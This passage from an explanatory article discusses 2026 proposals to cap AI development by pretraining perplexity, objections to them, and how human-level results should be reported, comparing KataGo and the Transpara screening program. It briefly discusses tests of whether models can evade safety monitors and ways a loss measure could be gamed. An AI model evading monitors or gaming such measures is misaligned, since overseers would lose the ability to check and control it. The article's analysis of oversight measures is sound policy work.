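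OpenAI's data support this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the models improved greatly in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the loss hardly changed. The loss then dropped a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, as pretraining started to contribute again.

Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Companies could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and a limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the first problem. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have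 infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, since it would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve it later.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes better text prediction as the main source of AI progress, with other methods mostly harnessing the intelligence it creates. But he would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that his list of problems includes progress outside pretraining. Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool. His strongest argument is therefore against using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose.

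Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score would be an average, so a model could stay under the limit and still be far better than any person at one dangerous skill. The evasion tests are more informative because each has a specific task and opponent. OpenAI's leaders also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test would resemble the matches between KataGo and its adversaries. The result would depend on how hard the testers tried to get the model past the monitor and how long the monitor's operators had to improve it.

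Neither company has settled which people an AI would have to exceed. If the limits rise with human ability, it matters whether people are measured working alone or with AI tools, since each new model could raise the standard for people using tools. OpenAI's post also doesn't state where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, describes it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be too harsh if companies agreed on a measure and a number, but they haven't yet.

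### What to report

A useful report of a human-level result would include four things besides the average. It would describe the opponents or cases, how the researchers chose them, and what help the people had. It would show how the errors were spread and how serious they were. It would state how much time, practice and computing power opponents had to study the system, and whether the system could adapt in return. It would also give the worst result anyone found and how hard they looked for it. The table gives these details for two systems.

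| | KataGo, 2022–23 | Transpara, German breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents or cases | Other programs, one of which had beaten four professionals; later, a trained adversary and a prepared amateur | 15,356 women, 115 of them with cancer |
| Average result | Estimated at about 650 Elo points above the best human | Found 102 cancers, against 88 for the average radiologist, but flagged 1,223 women, against 887 |
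| Errors | Misjudged groups that form a ring, which usually cost it the game | Missed 13 cancers, including 4 of an aggressive type |
| Time to adapt | The adversary trained with 14% of KataGo's computing power; the amateur studied the adversary's games | Not applicable, since patients don't try to exploit the program |
| Worst result found | Lost 97.3% of games to the adversary at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 to the amateur | Found 8 of the 12 cancers of the aggressive type |

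Researchers trained a program to find KataGo's weakness, whereas Transpara's worst result comes from dividing 115 cancers into types afterward and may be due to chance. A hospital would learn more from testing Transpara on several hundred cancers of the aggressive type, with radiologists reading the same images.
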